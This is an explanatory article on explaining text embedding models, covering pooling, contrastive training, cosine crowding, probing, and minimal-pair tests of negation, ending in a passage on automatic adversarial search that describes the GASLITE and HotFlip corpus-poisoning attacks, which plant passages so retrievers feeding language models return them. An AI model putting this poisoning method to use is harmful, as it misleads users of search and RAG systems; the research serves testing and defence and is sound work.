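# Explaining embedding models: adversarial inputs compared with probing and decoding

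## What an embedding model does and what an explanation of it must show

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, whose length is the same for every text. Developers train the model to give texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions, so software can compare texts by doing arithmetic on their vectors. Search engines use embeddings to find documents that match a query, and other systems use them to group documents, spot duplicates or sort messages into categories. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches passages whose embeddings are similar to the query's and passes them to a large language model, which uses them to write an answer. Some embedding models take more than text. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) announced a Google model that maps text, images, video and audio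 into a single space.

An embedding usually has several hundred to a few thousand numbers, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. When a search tool returns the wrong document, its operator has only two unlabelled vectors and a score to explain the error. Researchers have two main ways to learn more: they can construct inputs that produce wrong scores, or they can train a second model to predict properties of the text, or even reconstruct the text itself, from the vector.

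### From text to vector

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers. In every layer an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, so that "bank" ends up with one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. After the last layer there is still one vector per token, and a long text has more of them than a short one. Pooling reduces them to one. In their survey of the field, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, write the common pooling rules as a weighted sum,

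$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the final vector of token $i$. Mean pooling gives every token the weight $1/n$. First-token pooling puts all the weight on a special token at the start. Last-token pooling puts it on the final token, and this is the usual choice for models that began as text generators, because in those each token can draw only on the tokens before it and the last one alone has access to the whole text.

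EmbeddingGemma, a small open model from Google, passes the text through 24 layers with 768 numbers per token and averages the resulting token vectors. Two linear maps then expand the average to 3,072 numbers and reduce it back to 768 (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025, *EmbeddingGemma*). Alibaba's open models append an end-of-text token and take its vector, which has 1,024 to 4,096 numbers depending on the model's size (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3 Embedding*). They also put a written instruction in front of each query. The same query has a different embedding under a different instruction, so anyone explaining a score has to hold the instruction fixed.

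Averaging token vectors keeps their centre but discards how they are spread around it, so two quite different texts could in principle end up with nearly the same embedding. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured this effect on 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. They scored each pair from 0 to 1, with high scores for pairs whose averages are close but whose spreads differ. The mean score was 0.396 for BERT, a general language model, but only 0.029 and 0.018 for E5-base and GTE-base, two embedding models trained from it. These two score lower because their token vectors bunch tightly within each text, which leaves little spread to lose. An exception is all-MiniLM-L12-v2, which scored worse than the model it started from (0.313 against 0.242).

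### Contrastive training

What separates those embedding models from BERT is contrastive training. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, a title and its article, or two paraphrases. For the Qwen3 models a language model wrote about 150 million such pairs. Each text also needs negatives, texts that do not match it. The other pairs in the same training batch supply these for free, and developers often add "hard" negatives, near misses that resemble the right answer. The standard loss, InfoNCE, is

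$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i} e^{s(x,y_i^-)/\tau}}.$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of two embeddings, $y^+$ is the match for $x$, the $y_i^-$ are the negatives, and the temperature $\tau$ is a constant that sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses a temperature of 0.02. At that value, a match with similarity 0.80 and one negative with similarity 0.70 give a loss of about 0.007. If the negative's similarity is also 0.80, the loss is 0.69. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, which moves matching texts closer together in the embedding space and negatives further from $x$.

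This loss depends on the embeddings only through their similarities. No term in it rewards coordinates that a person could read, so there is little reason to expect them. The loss also depends only on differences between similarities, so adding 0.5 to every similarity leaves it unchanged. The choice of training pairs determines what "similar" means, since a model trained on questions and answers must give high scores to texts with different meanings. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025), a single score may combine sameness of meaning, looser relatedness, paraphrase, relevance to a query, and overlap in wording.

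### Cosine similarity and crowding

A search system embeds all its documents in advance and stores the vectors in an index. When a query arrives, the system embeds that too and returns the documents whose vectors are most similar. The simplest measure is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the two lengths, so that only direction counts:

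$$a \cdot b = \sum_i a_i b_i, \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The vectors $a = (2, 1, 2)$, $b = (1, 2, 2)$ and $c = (1, 2, -2)$ each have length 3. The dot product of $a$ and $b$ is $2 + 2 + 4 = 8$, and their cosine similarity is $8/9$, or about 0.89. The dot product of $a$ and $c$ is $2 + 2 - 4 = 0$, so their cosine similarity is also 0. Doubling $b$ would double its dot product with $a$ but leave their cosine similarity unchanged.

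Adding 10 to the third coordinate of all three vectors raises the cosine of $a$ and $b$ to 0.993 and that of $a$ and $c$ to 0.986. By cosine, $b$ is still closer to $a$ than $c$ is, but the gap has shrunk from 0.89 to 0.007. Real embedding spaces show the same effect, called anisotropy, to varying degrees. The embeddings lie in a narrow cone, and unrelated texts have a similarity well above zero. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured anisotropy in nineteen models, four of which show the range.

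| Model | Mean cosine of random text pairs | Share of variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (plain language model) | 0.996 | 0.411 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.002 |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.002 |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.003 |

A score of 0.7 between two texts is thus unremarkable in E5-large and striking in all-mpnet-base. Whether crowding also spoils the ranking of pairs is a separate matter, and here the second column of numbers counts for more. On the nine models with over one percent of their variance in a single coordinate, the best of the other simple similarity measures beat cosine by 0.055 in rank correlation with the reference labels. On the remaining ten, E5-large among them, the advantage was 0.001. When Parupudi removed the ten dominant directions from the nine crowded models, cosine's own correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions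 closed very little of the gap. (Parupudi stops short of calling this causal proof, since the removal also takes out whatever else those directions carry.)

Contrastive training tends to reduce crowding, and some developers add a training term to reduce it further. EmbeddingGemma's term penalises the squared dot product between the embeddings of different texts in a batch. However, *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that the best amount of spread varies with the task.

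### Three questions, and what counts as an answer

Suppose a law firm's search tool returns a lease that requires three months' notice for the query "termination without notice". The user may want to know why the two texts scored as similar. The score is computed from both texts' embeddings, so an explanation has to address the texts together. Opitz and colleagues argue that this is why the usual tools for explaining classifiers, which rate the parts of a single input, do not transfer to similarity scores.

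Someone else may ask what one vector contains, without comparing it to a second text. A hospital that stores embeddings of patient notes on an outside server, for example, would want to know whether a diagnosis or a name can be recovered from them. The firm's technical staff want to know how the model behaves in general, such as whether it reliably separates clauses that require notice from clauses that waive it. Explaining one score can't answer that, so they need to measure an error rate on a sample of inputs.

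An explanation of a model can sound right and still be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. They argue that human judges can measure only plausibility, because a person who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the sensible-looking highlights and rejecting the silly ones, even though the highlights do not reflect the model's computation.

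Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it will differ from the model on some inputs, and the useful question is how often and where. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it, and cites explanation methods whose output cannot be about the model, because it stays the same after a researcher randomises the model's weights. A check that can refute an explanation is fairly easy to state for embedding models, because the thing to explain is a number. If someone claims that two texts score high because both mention a landlord, one can remove the landlord from one text and see whether the score falls.

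### Encoded versus used

A property of the text can be readable from an embedding and still have almost no effect on the similarity score. The property is then encoded but hardly used. Lin (2025), in *Perceptual Reality Transformer*, gives a small construction that shows how. Let most of a vector hold the content of a sentence, as a unit vector $u$, and let one last coordinate hold a qualification, $+\epsilon$ for "I saw it" and $-\epsilon$ for "I imagined it". The query is $q = (u, \epsilon)$. A faithful paraphrase $p = (u', \epsilon)$ uses other words, so its content vector has a similarity $\rho$ to $u$ that is a little below 1. A sentence $n = (u, -\epsilon)$ keeps the wording and reverses the qualification. Then

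$$\cos(q,p) - \cos(q,n) = \frac{\rho - 1 + 2\epsilon^2}{1 + \epsilon^2}.$$

The wrong sentence scores higher whenever $2\epsilon^2 < 1 - \rho$. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the difference is about $-0.02$, even though the last coordinate always distinguishes the two meanings. "Unused" is therefore a matter of degree in a final embedding, because every coordinate enters the dot product but the others can easily outweigh a small one.

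Lin found the same split in real models, using template sentences about visual experiences. When two opposite sentences differed in duration, motion, location or control over the experience, the small encoder MiniLM never gave a sentence a higher cosine similarity to its paraphrase than to its barely changed opposite. Yet probes, simple classifiers trained on the same encoder's embeddings, told opposite meanings apart 83.9 percent of the time on average over seven kinds of distinction. The probes had an advantage, since each was trained on labelled examples of the one distinction it tested, but their success shows that a bad cosine result does not prove the information is missing. Probes on the text encoder of CLIP, an image-and-text model, were right only 64.0 percent of the time, so some of the distinctions may be missing from its embeddings or stored in a form that a simple classifier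 cannot use.

Studies of general language models support the same conclusion. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compares two embeddings of the same sentence, one made by averaging the tokens and one taken from the special first token. In Electra and DeBERTa the two were almost at right angles, with cosine near zero, yet linear probes performed about equally well with either one on a range of linguistic tasks. In RoBERTa the two were close together but performed very differently. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) examines the internal vectors of three language models in conversation. A linear probe identified which of thirty personas was present with an AUROC of 0.972, 0.733 and 0.804 (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random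 negative one, so 0.5 is guessing). Cosine scored about 0.2 lower in each model. Restricting it to ten well-chosen directions out of 4,096 recovered more than half of that gap, which fits Lin's view that the rest of the vector obscures a real signal.

A successful probe does not prove that the model relies on the property the probe detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, warns that a representation may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

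### The two routes

In adversarial testing, the tester builds inputs, by hand or by automatic search, on which the similarity scores go wrong, and works out from the failures what the scores respond to. Many of the hand-built inputs are minimal pairs, two texts that differ by a small edit which changes the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which negating a long sentence about research grants left its similarity to the original at 0.98, while changing "may be" to "may very well be", which hardly alters the meaning, gave 0.96. Such results bear on what the model uses, both for single scores and in its general behaviour, but they leave open what else the vector holds. The tester needs only an API, a paid service that accepts a text and returns its vector, unless the search method follows the model's gradients, which requires its weights. Google's *Gemini Embedding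 2 model* page, for instance, lists inputs of up to 8,192 tokens and vectors of 128 to 3,072 numbers.

Probing and decoding start from the vector. A probe predicts one chosen property of the text, such as its topic or whether it contains a negation. A decoder produces a richer output, either named features or text. Inversion is a form of decoding that tries to recover the original wording. These methods answer the hospital's question directly, but they only show that the vector encodes information, and a further test is needed to determine how that information affects the scores. They require more data than adversarial testing does, including many texts with their embeddings and, for a probe, labels. An API is usually enough to study the final embedding. Researchers need the weights to examine the token vectors before pooling or the layers in between, or to alter something inside the model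 and observe the result. This is possible with EmbeddingGemma and the Qwen3 models, which have public weights.

Researchers use "probing" for two different methods, which causes confusion. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) uses it to mean training a classifier on a model's internal vectors. Elsewhere, "adversarial probing" means sending a model crafted inputs and observing its output, without training a classifier. It is safer to use "probe" only for the trained classifier or regression and to call the work with crafted inputs "adversarial testing".

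Opitz and colleagues survey two other families of methods that lie outside both routes. Attribution methods take a trained model and divide a similarity score among pairs of tokens, one from each text; in the exact version the shares add up to the score. They need the model's weights and a lot of computation, with two backward passes through the network for every number in the embedding, or 1,536 for a vector of 768. The other family builds embeddings that are interpretable by design. In one variant, each coordinate answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is about sports. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) adopts this approach. Another variant splits the vector into parts for aspects such as negation or number, so a user can see that shared concepts raise the similarity score of "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" while the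 difference in quantity lowers it. These designs usually require training a new model, and the question-based ones do not yet seem to match ordinary embeddings in accuracy. Opitz and colleagues do not consider any of the methods they cover guaranteed to be faithful, and they recommend treating each as a separate piece of evidence. By that standard, they consider it already well supported that similarity models take too little account of negation.

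## Testing a model with small edits that change the meaning

In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, a negated sentence about research grants kept a similarity of 0.98 to the original, but this was one pair embedded by one model. To generalize about how a model's scores respond to negation, a tester needs many such pairs, plus pairs of another kind for comparison. The tester chooses a distinction, writes anchor sentences and variants of each, embeds them all, computes the cosine similarities and counts how often they are in the right order. The hardest part is choosing the variants, because a poor choice can make a model that gets every fair comparison right appear to rank everything backwards.

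### Writing and scoring the pairs

The distinction should matter to the model's users. The law firm searching for "termination without notice" cares about negation, while an investor cares about quantities and their direction. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) includes the pair "Stock A rose by 2%" and "Stock A fell by 2%". Other common choices are antonyms and swapped roles, where "the snake bites the tiger" becomes "the tiger bites the snake".

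The simplest way to produce variants is by rule. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) takes a thousand sentences from Reddit comments and replaces one word in each with a synonym, an antonym, a typo or a word guessed by BERT. It also negates each sentence in two ways. The synonyms and typos are as useful as the antonyms because they show how much the score moves when a word changes but the meaning stays the same.

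*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) edits the meaning more directly. A parser turns a sentence into a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose labelled edges record who does what to whom. A rule then changes the graph, for instance by negating a verb or swapping two nodes, and a second network writes a new sentence from the result. Both networks make mistakes, so the method filters the output with a classifier that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. Two annotators read 200 of the pairs that passed this filter, and each found a changed meaning in at least 98 percent.

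Many testers score models with triplets, each made up of an anchor, a variant that keeps its meaning and a variant that changes it. Triplet accuracy is the share of triplets in which the same-meaning variant has the higher cosine with the anchor, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC compares the cosine of every same-meaning pair with that of every changed-meaning pair, across all anchors. Both measures depend only on the order of the cosines, so the tester does not have to decide whether 0.95 is high in a space where most embeddings are close together.

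The tester has to decide which order is right. Ranking a sentence's opposite above its paraphrase is an error, but a high cosine between a sentence and its opposite is not an error in itself, because both are about the same subject. Cosine similarity cannot produce some orders. In a search for contradictions, for example, the contradicting sentence should score high with both the query and the query's paraphrase, since it contradicts them equally. *MOLDCAST* (2026) points out that all three sentences would then lie close together, and the paraphrase would score as high with the query as the contradiction does.

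### How word overlap gets mixed up with meaning

The obvious design is to write a reversal and a paraphrase for each anchor and see which scores higher. But people reverse a sentence by changing a word or two, and they paraphrase it by changing most of the words. A standard measure of shared wording is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of words,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of words in both sentences divided by the number in either. In the pairs that Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined, natural reversals had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 to their anchors and full restatements about 0.06. In a test made of such pairs, every pair with opposite meanings also shares most of its words, and every pair with the same meaning shares almost none. A low score could come from either difference.

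The remedy is to write four variants of each anchor, so that each meaning appears in both close and distant wording. Take the anchor "The tenant must give notice before leaving", and suppose that a model gives these (invented) cosines:

| | Close wording (Jaccard 0.75) | Distant wording (Jaccard 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "The tenant must give notice before departing": 0.97 | "Anyone renting has to warn the landlord ahead of moving out": 0.75 |
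| Opposite meaning | "The tenant needn't give notice before leaving": 0.95 | "Anyone renting can move out with no warning to the landlord": 0.70 |

The obvious design compares only two of these cells, the close reversal at 0.95 and the distant paraphrase at 0.75. The reversal scores higher despite its changed meaning, so if all the anchors give similar numbers, AUROC is 0. Comparing sentences within each column gives an AUROC of 1 in both columns, because the same-meaning sentence scores higher each time (0.97 against 0.95, and 0.75 against 0.70). The model and its embeddings are the same in the two calculations. Pooling all four cells gives an AUROC of 0.75, because the same-meaning sentence scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons.

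In the table, changing the wording lowers the cosine by 0.22 to 0.25, while changing the meaning lowers it by only 0.02 to 0.05. As a result, no single threshold works for both pairs, even though the ranking within each column is perfect. A threshold of 0.96 sorts the close pair correctly but rejects the distant paraphrase, and a threshold of 0.72 sorts the distant pair correctly but accepts the close reversal.

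### Nine encoder configurations under both designs

Frias built a balanced set of this kind in August 2026. Its two tasks are to tell whether two hypotheses are the same and whether an instruction keeps its constraint after a rewrite. Each task has ten anchors with four variants each, for 80 pairs in all. A language model generated the texts, and Frias matched their word overlap before loading any encoders, so the choice of pairs could not favour any of them. Frias tested seven encoders, two of them in two settings each, which gave nine configurations and 18 combinations of configuration and task.

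In the naive design, which used only close reversals and distant paraphrases, Frias found an AUROC of exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations and at most 0.040 in the others. In the balanced design, which made comparisons only within a wording level, the same combinations scored between 0.440 and 0.815, with a median of 0.740 on one task and 0.728 on the other. The weakest encoder was nomic-embed-text-v1.5, which stayed near chance both at its full length and when shortened to 256 numbers. On close wording alone, BGE scored 0.900 on the first task and 0.790 on the second, while mxbai scored 0.895 and 0.820. Every encoder scored near 0 in the naive design, which hid the large differences between them.

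To check that the set-up worked, Frias also tested whether cosine could separate close wording from distant wording when the meaning was the same. It did so almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.975 to 1.000 in every configuration, partly because the two levels are so far apart. When Frias compared pairs that differed only slightly in overlap, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93. As in the invented example, the best cut-off also moved between wording levels, by a median of 0.264.

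An earlier comparison in Frias's study was also confounded by word overlap. It found that a reversal moved the embedding less than a restatement did in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3, and for a time this was a headline claim of the study. But the reversals shared most of their words with the anchor, while the restatements shared almost none. With overlap held constant, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

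However, each cell has only ten pairs, so the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for BGE's 0.900 runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and most intervals within a single wording level include chance. One person labelled the pairs, and all the texts are short software or clinical instructions in one project's style. The study is strong evidence that the design can reverse the verdict, since the same encoders and anchors gave both results, but much weaker evidence about which encoder is better.

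### Replacing the paraphrase with a translation

Li and colleagues found the same effect in a larger benchmark. They tested 29 models on triplets from two collections of paraphrases. The paraphrases had an average Jaccard similarity to the originals of 0.90 in the first collection and 0.40 in the second. On a score that combines triplet accuracy and AUROC, LaBSE, a model trained to match translations, fell from 0.97 on the first collection to 0.54 on the second. The best model, sentence-t5-large, fell from 0.95 to 0.80. The source texts also differ, so overlap may not explain the whole drop, but the confound predicts a drop in this direction because an edited copy can more easily rank closer to the anchor than the true paraphrase does when the paraphrase shares fewer words with the anchor.

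A translation avoids much of this problem. Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, embed a text in another language and two English sentences, one the original and the other an edited version of it. The edited sentence gains no advantage from wording, because neither English sentence shares much vocabulary with the translation. They make the edits with the method from *Sentence Smith* and cover more than 275 languages in three collections. Their triplet accuracies on the 200-language collection, averaged over languages, include these:

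| Model | Negation | Swapped roles | Antonym | More general word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5-large-instruct | 0.945 | 0.882 | 0.904 | 0.889 |
| LaBSE | 0.896 | 0.903 | 0.884 | 0.903 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.871 | 0.765 | 0.798 | 0.775 |
| nomic-embed-text-v2 | 0.788 | 0.797 | 0.807 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.704 |

Negation was the easiest edit on average in all three collections. In this collection, the 17 models averaged 0.84 on negation and 0.79 to 0.80 on the other edits. But negation was the hardest of the four edits for nomic-embed-text-v2, and LaBSE did slightly better on swapped roles than on negation. Larger models did not always score higher. The largest Qwen3 model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.80 across the collections, while the far smaller LaBSE averaged 0.88.

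These accuracies depend on more than sensitivity to the edit. They are higher for languages with more text in a common pretraining corpus (a rank correlation of 0.77 on the 200 languages), so a low score for a rare language may reflect poor coverage of the whole language. In one collection, they also fall by 16 percent from single sentences to paragraphs, where the edit still changes only one sentence. This drop matters for search systems, which usually embed passages.

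The editing method can also make the test too easy. A network rewrites the whole sentence from the graph and sometimes damages a name. One antonym example from Li and colleagues changes "can" to "could no longer" but also turns the minister David Willetts into David Blankts. A model could reject that sentence because of the wrong surname. Michail and colleagues inspected 200 pairs from each of their collections and accepted at least 99 percent as valid minimal pairs, so severe damage may be rare. A fair control would still be to rewrite the original sentence from its unedited graph.

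An earlier test from the same group suggests that names have a large effect on the scores. In *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples*, Michail, Clematide and Sennrich (2025) introduced a task called cross-lingual semantic discrimination (CLSD). They took German and French news sentences with their translations and had GPT-4 write four distractors for each, with similar words and structure but a different meaning. For example, "The Left Party adopts its programme" became "The Left Party refuses its programme". The model has to rank the true translation above all four distractors. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time, while the five models succeeded 82 to 95 percent, with LaBSE the best on average. When GPT-4 changed only one word, replacing a proper noun lowered the similarity more than replacing any other kind of word,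 in both languages and for every model.

Besides the translation, CLSD gives a more favourable picture than Frias's test because its prompt asked for tricky sentences in general. The resulting distractors change names, actions and sometimes several things at once, and their average Jaccard similarity to the original is only 0.47. A high score therefore shows that a model can handle a mixture of changes, some of them easy, but not that it can handle negation. Translating the sentences before comparing them also affects the result. LaBSE lost 2.6 points when the researchers first translated everything into English. In most of the cases they examined, specific German or French terms had become broad English ones, which blurred the difference between the true sentence and its distractors.

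### An inserted article as the control

In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) insert one word into a sentence instead of paraphrasing it. The word is either "not", which changes the meaning, or an article such as "the", which mostly leaves the meaning unchanged. Both edits add one word, so the number of changed words can't explain a difference in their effects. The researchers make up to three variants of each kind per sentence, compute the cosine between each variant's embedding and the original's, and plot the two distributions as smoothed curves, which they call concept separation curves. The overlap of the curves ranges from 0, when the two kinds of edit are fully separate, to 1, when they are indistinguishable.

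On short Dutch descriptions of job skills, GroNLP, a Dutch encoder, had an overlap of 0.02, and the negated sentences were further from the originals, as they should be. On English web text, its overlap was 0.94. LaBSE did best on all the English collections, with overlaps of 0.35 to 0.56. MPNet and RobBERTa had overlaps above 0.94 on every collection. For most models, the overlap was higher with longer sentences, since one word is a smaller part of a long sentence.

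A low overlap doesn't necessarily have much to do with meaning, though. One of the baselines, TF-IDF, only counts words and gives rare ones more weight. It had an overlap of 0.45 on a set of English survey questions, better than every neural model except LaBSE, presumably because "not" is rarer than "the". Overlap also doesn't show which edit moved the embedding further. FastText, an older word-based method, had an overlap of 0.67 on the Dutch skills, but the article moved the embedding further than the negation did.

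Another reason to be cautious about the MPNet result is that many of its cosines were close to -1, which would mean that inserting one word almost completely reversed the vector's direction. Keuren and colleagues attribute this to the shift in word positions. But *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) reports cosines of 0.72 to 0.81 from an MPNet encoder between "Global warming is real" and three sentences with quite different wording, one of which calls global warming a hoax. The two groups may have used different versions of the model or run it differently.

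### Captions that name absent sounds

The worst results on negation come from audio. *The Sound of Absence* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) tests models, mostly from the CLAP family, that embed sound clips and captions in one space so that users can search recordings with words. In one test, the model chooses among four captions for a clip. The models were correct 41 to 85 percent of the time when the right caption described only sounds in the clip, but 0.2 to 7.1 percent of the time when it stated that a sound was absent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

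A model can score that far below chance without treating "no" as "yes" if it only matches the sounds a caption names. A caption that correctly denies thunder still names a sound that isn't in the clip, while a wrong caption may deny a sound that can be heard. Such a model would choose the wrong caption nearly every time.

A second, more controlled experiment measured how much "no" changes the caption's embedding. Kuan and Lee built 1,000 items with queries of the form "P, with no Y", where P stands for two sounds and Y for a third. To allow for crowding, they did not read the query's cosine with its affirmative version "P, with Y" (here $c_{\text{with}}$) on its own. They placed it on a scale that runs from the query's cosine with an unrelated caption, $c_{\text{other}}$, to its cosine with a paraphrase, $c_{\text{same}}$:

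$$\frac{c_{\text{with}} - c_{\text{other}}}{c_{\text{same}} - c_{\text{other}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the affirmative caption is as far from the query as an unrelated caption, and a value of 1 means it is as close as a paraphrase. The average over five CLAP models was 1.07. Removing "no" moved the embedding only 30 percent as far as replacing one of the named sounds did.

Word overlap probably contributes to both figures. The affirmative caption drops one word from the query, whereas the paraphrase reverses the order of the two sounds and replaces "no" with "without". Replacing a sound can also change more than one word. The comparison with recordings is better evidence, because a recording shares no words with either caption. For each item, Kuan and Lee mixed two clips that differed only in whether they contained Y or a similar filler sound, and subtracted the score of the clip without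 Y from that of the clip with it. For CLAP, the average difference was +0.072 with the affirmative caption, which is the correct sign. It was +0.018 with the negated caption, when it should have been negative. For WAVE-7B, a newer model derived from a large language model, the figures were +0.022 and +0.016. "No" therefore weakened the preference for Y by three quarters in CLAP and about a quarter in WAVE-7B, but did not reverse it.

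### Why the verdicts on negation differ

Negation was the easiest edit for models to handle in *ALEE* but among the hardest in *Sentence Smith*, where models failed on 31 percent of antonym edits, 29 percent of negations, 21 percent of role swaps and 9 percent of edits that used more general words. The editing method is nearly the same in both, but one difference is what the edited sentence is compared with. In *Sentence Smith*, a model fails if it rates the edited sentence as more similar to the original than a paraphrase is, and this happens more often when the edit changes fewer words. In *ALEE*, changing fewer words doesn't give the edited sentence that advantage.

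The filters also differ. Li and colleagues kept only edits that the classifier rated as contradictions with over 90 percent confidence. Replacing "snake" with "animal" rarely contradicts the original, so the edits that pass this filter tend to be drastic and easy to spot. *ALEE* rejects only edits whose meaning is too close to the original, so it keeps the subtle replacements.

*ALEE* and the audio study both avoid shared wording but get different results, so word overlap can't explain the difference between them. The two tasks require different things of a model. When an English sentence is negated, its "not" has no counterpart in the translation, and a model can lower the score because of that mismatch alone. Swapping two roles creates no such mismatch, since every word still has a counterpart. Mismatch doesn't help with recordings either. To rank the clips correctly, the model has to treat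 the mention of thunder as a reason to score thunder lower. Training may add to the difference. LaBSE was trained on translations, with near misses as negatives, while audio captions overwhelmingly describe sounds that are present. No experiment has varied the task and the training separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

### From a wrong score to its cause

In a minimal pair, the tester changes the input and holds the model fixed, so the edit caused the change in the score, which a correlation alone could not establish. However, every edit changes several things at once. Adding "not" also adds a token, shifts the positions of later tokens, and may make the sentence ungrammatical. Inserting an article controls for the extra token, matched variants control for the amount of shared wording, and a translation removes most of the shared wording. A tester who has used only one of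 these controls can attribute the change to negation rather than to the factor it controls for, but cannot yet rule out the other factors.

A wrong ranking also doesn't show whether the embedding lacks the distinction or gives it too little weight, and it takes a trained probe to tell. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) suggests the second explanation for encoders of images and text. It reports that "not" shifts the text embedding in a fairly consistent direction across concepts, by 31 percent of the vector's length, even though matching with images fails. Kuan and Lee tried changing the weight directly by subtracting a fifth of the denied sound's embedding from the caption's. WAVE-7B's accuracy on the caption questions rose from 43.5 to 54.5 percent on one dataset, which supports the view that the named sound had been shifting the score in the wrong direction. The same subtraction improved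 search over the full collection by only about two points.

Failures on minimal pairs do not reveal what in the model's history produced them, but retraining can test a candidate. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences, then trained MPNet to keep the hedged versions close and push the negated ones away. The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the one with "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85. On NevIR, a retrieval test, the share of correct answers rose from 8.1 to 40.6 percent. (Each NevIR item has two contrasting queries and two documents, and the model must rank the documents correctly for both. Guessing gives 25 percent, but a model that returned the same ranking for both queries would always score 0.)

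The same architecture ranked negated sentences much better after different training, so compressing a text into one vector does not make poor ranking unavoidable. But MPNet's average on a set of general retrieval tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8, and more training data of this kind brought further gains on negation and further losses elsewhere. Truong and colleagues trained and tested on distinctions they had chosen in advance, as anyone testing with minimal pairs must. Finding failures that nobody has thought of requires an automatic search.

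## Searching automatically for inputs that disrupt the model

In an automatic search, the tester first chooses a failure and expresses it as a number, such as the similarity between a worthless passage and a query. A program then repeatedly rewrites the passage to increase that number. The result is an estimate of the model's worst case. The law firm could use minimal pairs to estimate what share of notice clauses its search tool misranks, and an automatic search to find out whether somebody could write a document that the tool returns for nearly every question about leases.

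If the program finds a document that disrupts the model, anyone can embed it and confirm the failure. The model may still be vulnerable if the program finds nothing, because a better program might succeed.

### A target for the search

Ben-Tov and Sharif describe a search method called GASLITE in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), presented at the security conference CCS in 2025. They assume the attacker has the model's weights and can add a few passages to a collection, as anyone can on Wikipedia or Reddit, but cannot read the rest of the collection or change the model. Each added passage begins with a fixed statement that the attacker wants people to read, followed by 100 tokens that GASLITE chooses.

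A passage $p$ reaches the top ten for a query if it is more similar to the query than the tenth-best passage in the collection. The attacker can't see that passage's score, so GASLITE maximises the average similarity to a sample of queries $q_1, \dots, q_n$. With $E$ for the embedding model,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(q_i)\cdot E(p) = \bar q \cdot E(p), \qquad \bar q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(q_i).$$

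A passage's average dot product with many query embeddings equals its dot product with their mean, $\bar q$. The program can therefore compute $\bar q$ once and look for a text whose embedding points in the same direction. Inversion is a similar search, but it tries to recover the original text behind a vector, whereas here any text with a suitable embedding will do. An attacker who can add several passages sorts the sample queries into that many clusters and searches for one passage to match the mean of each.

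Using the mean also saves time. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran an older attack by Zhong and colleagues that compares the passage with each query separately. Replacing these comparisons with the mean cut the time needed to build a 50-token passage from four hours to 15 minutes. The attack became slightly less successful against two of the five models and more successful against the other three.

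### Ranking swaps by gradient, then checking them

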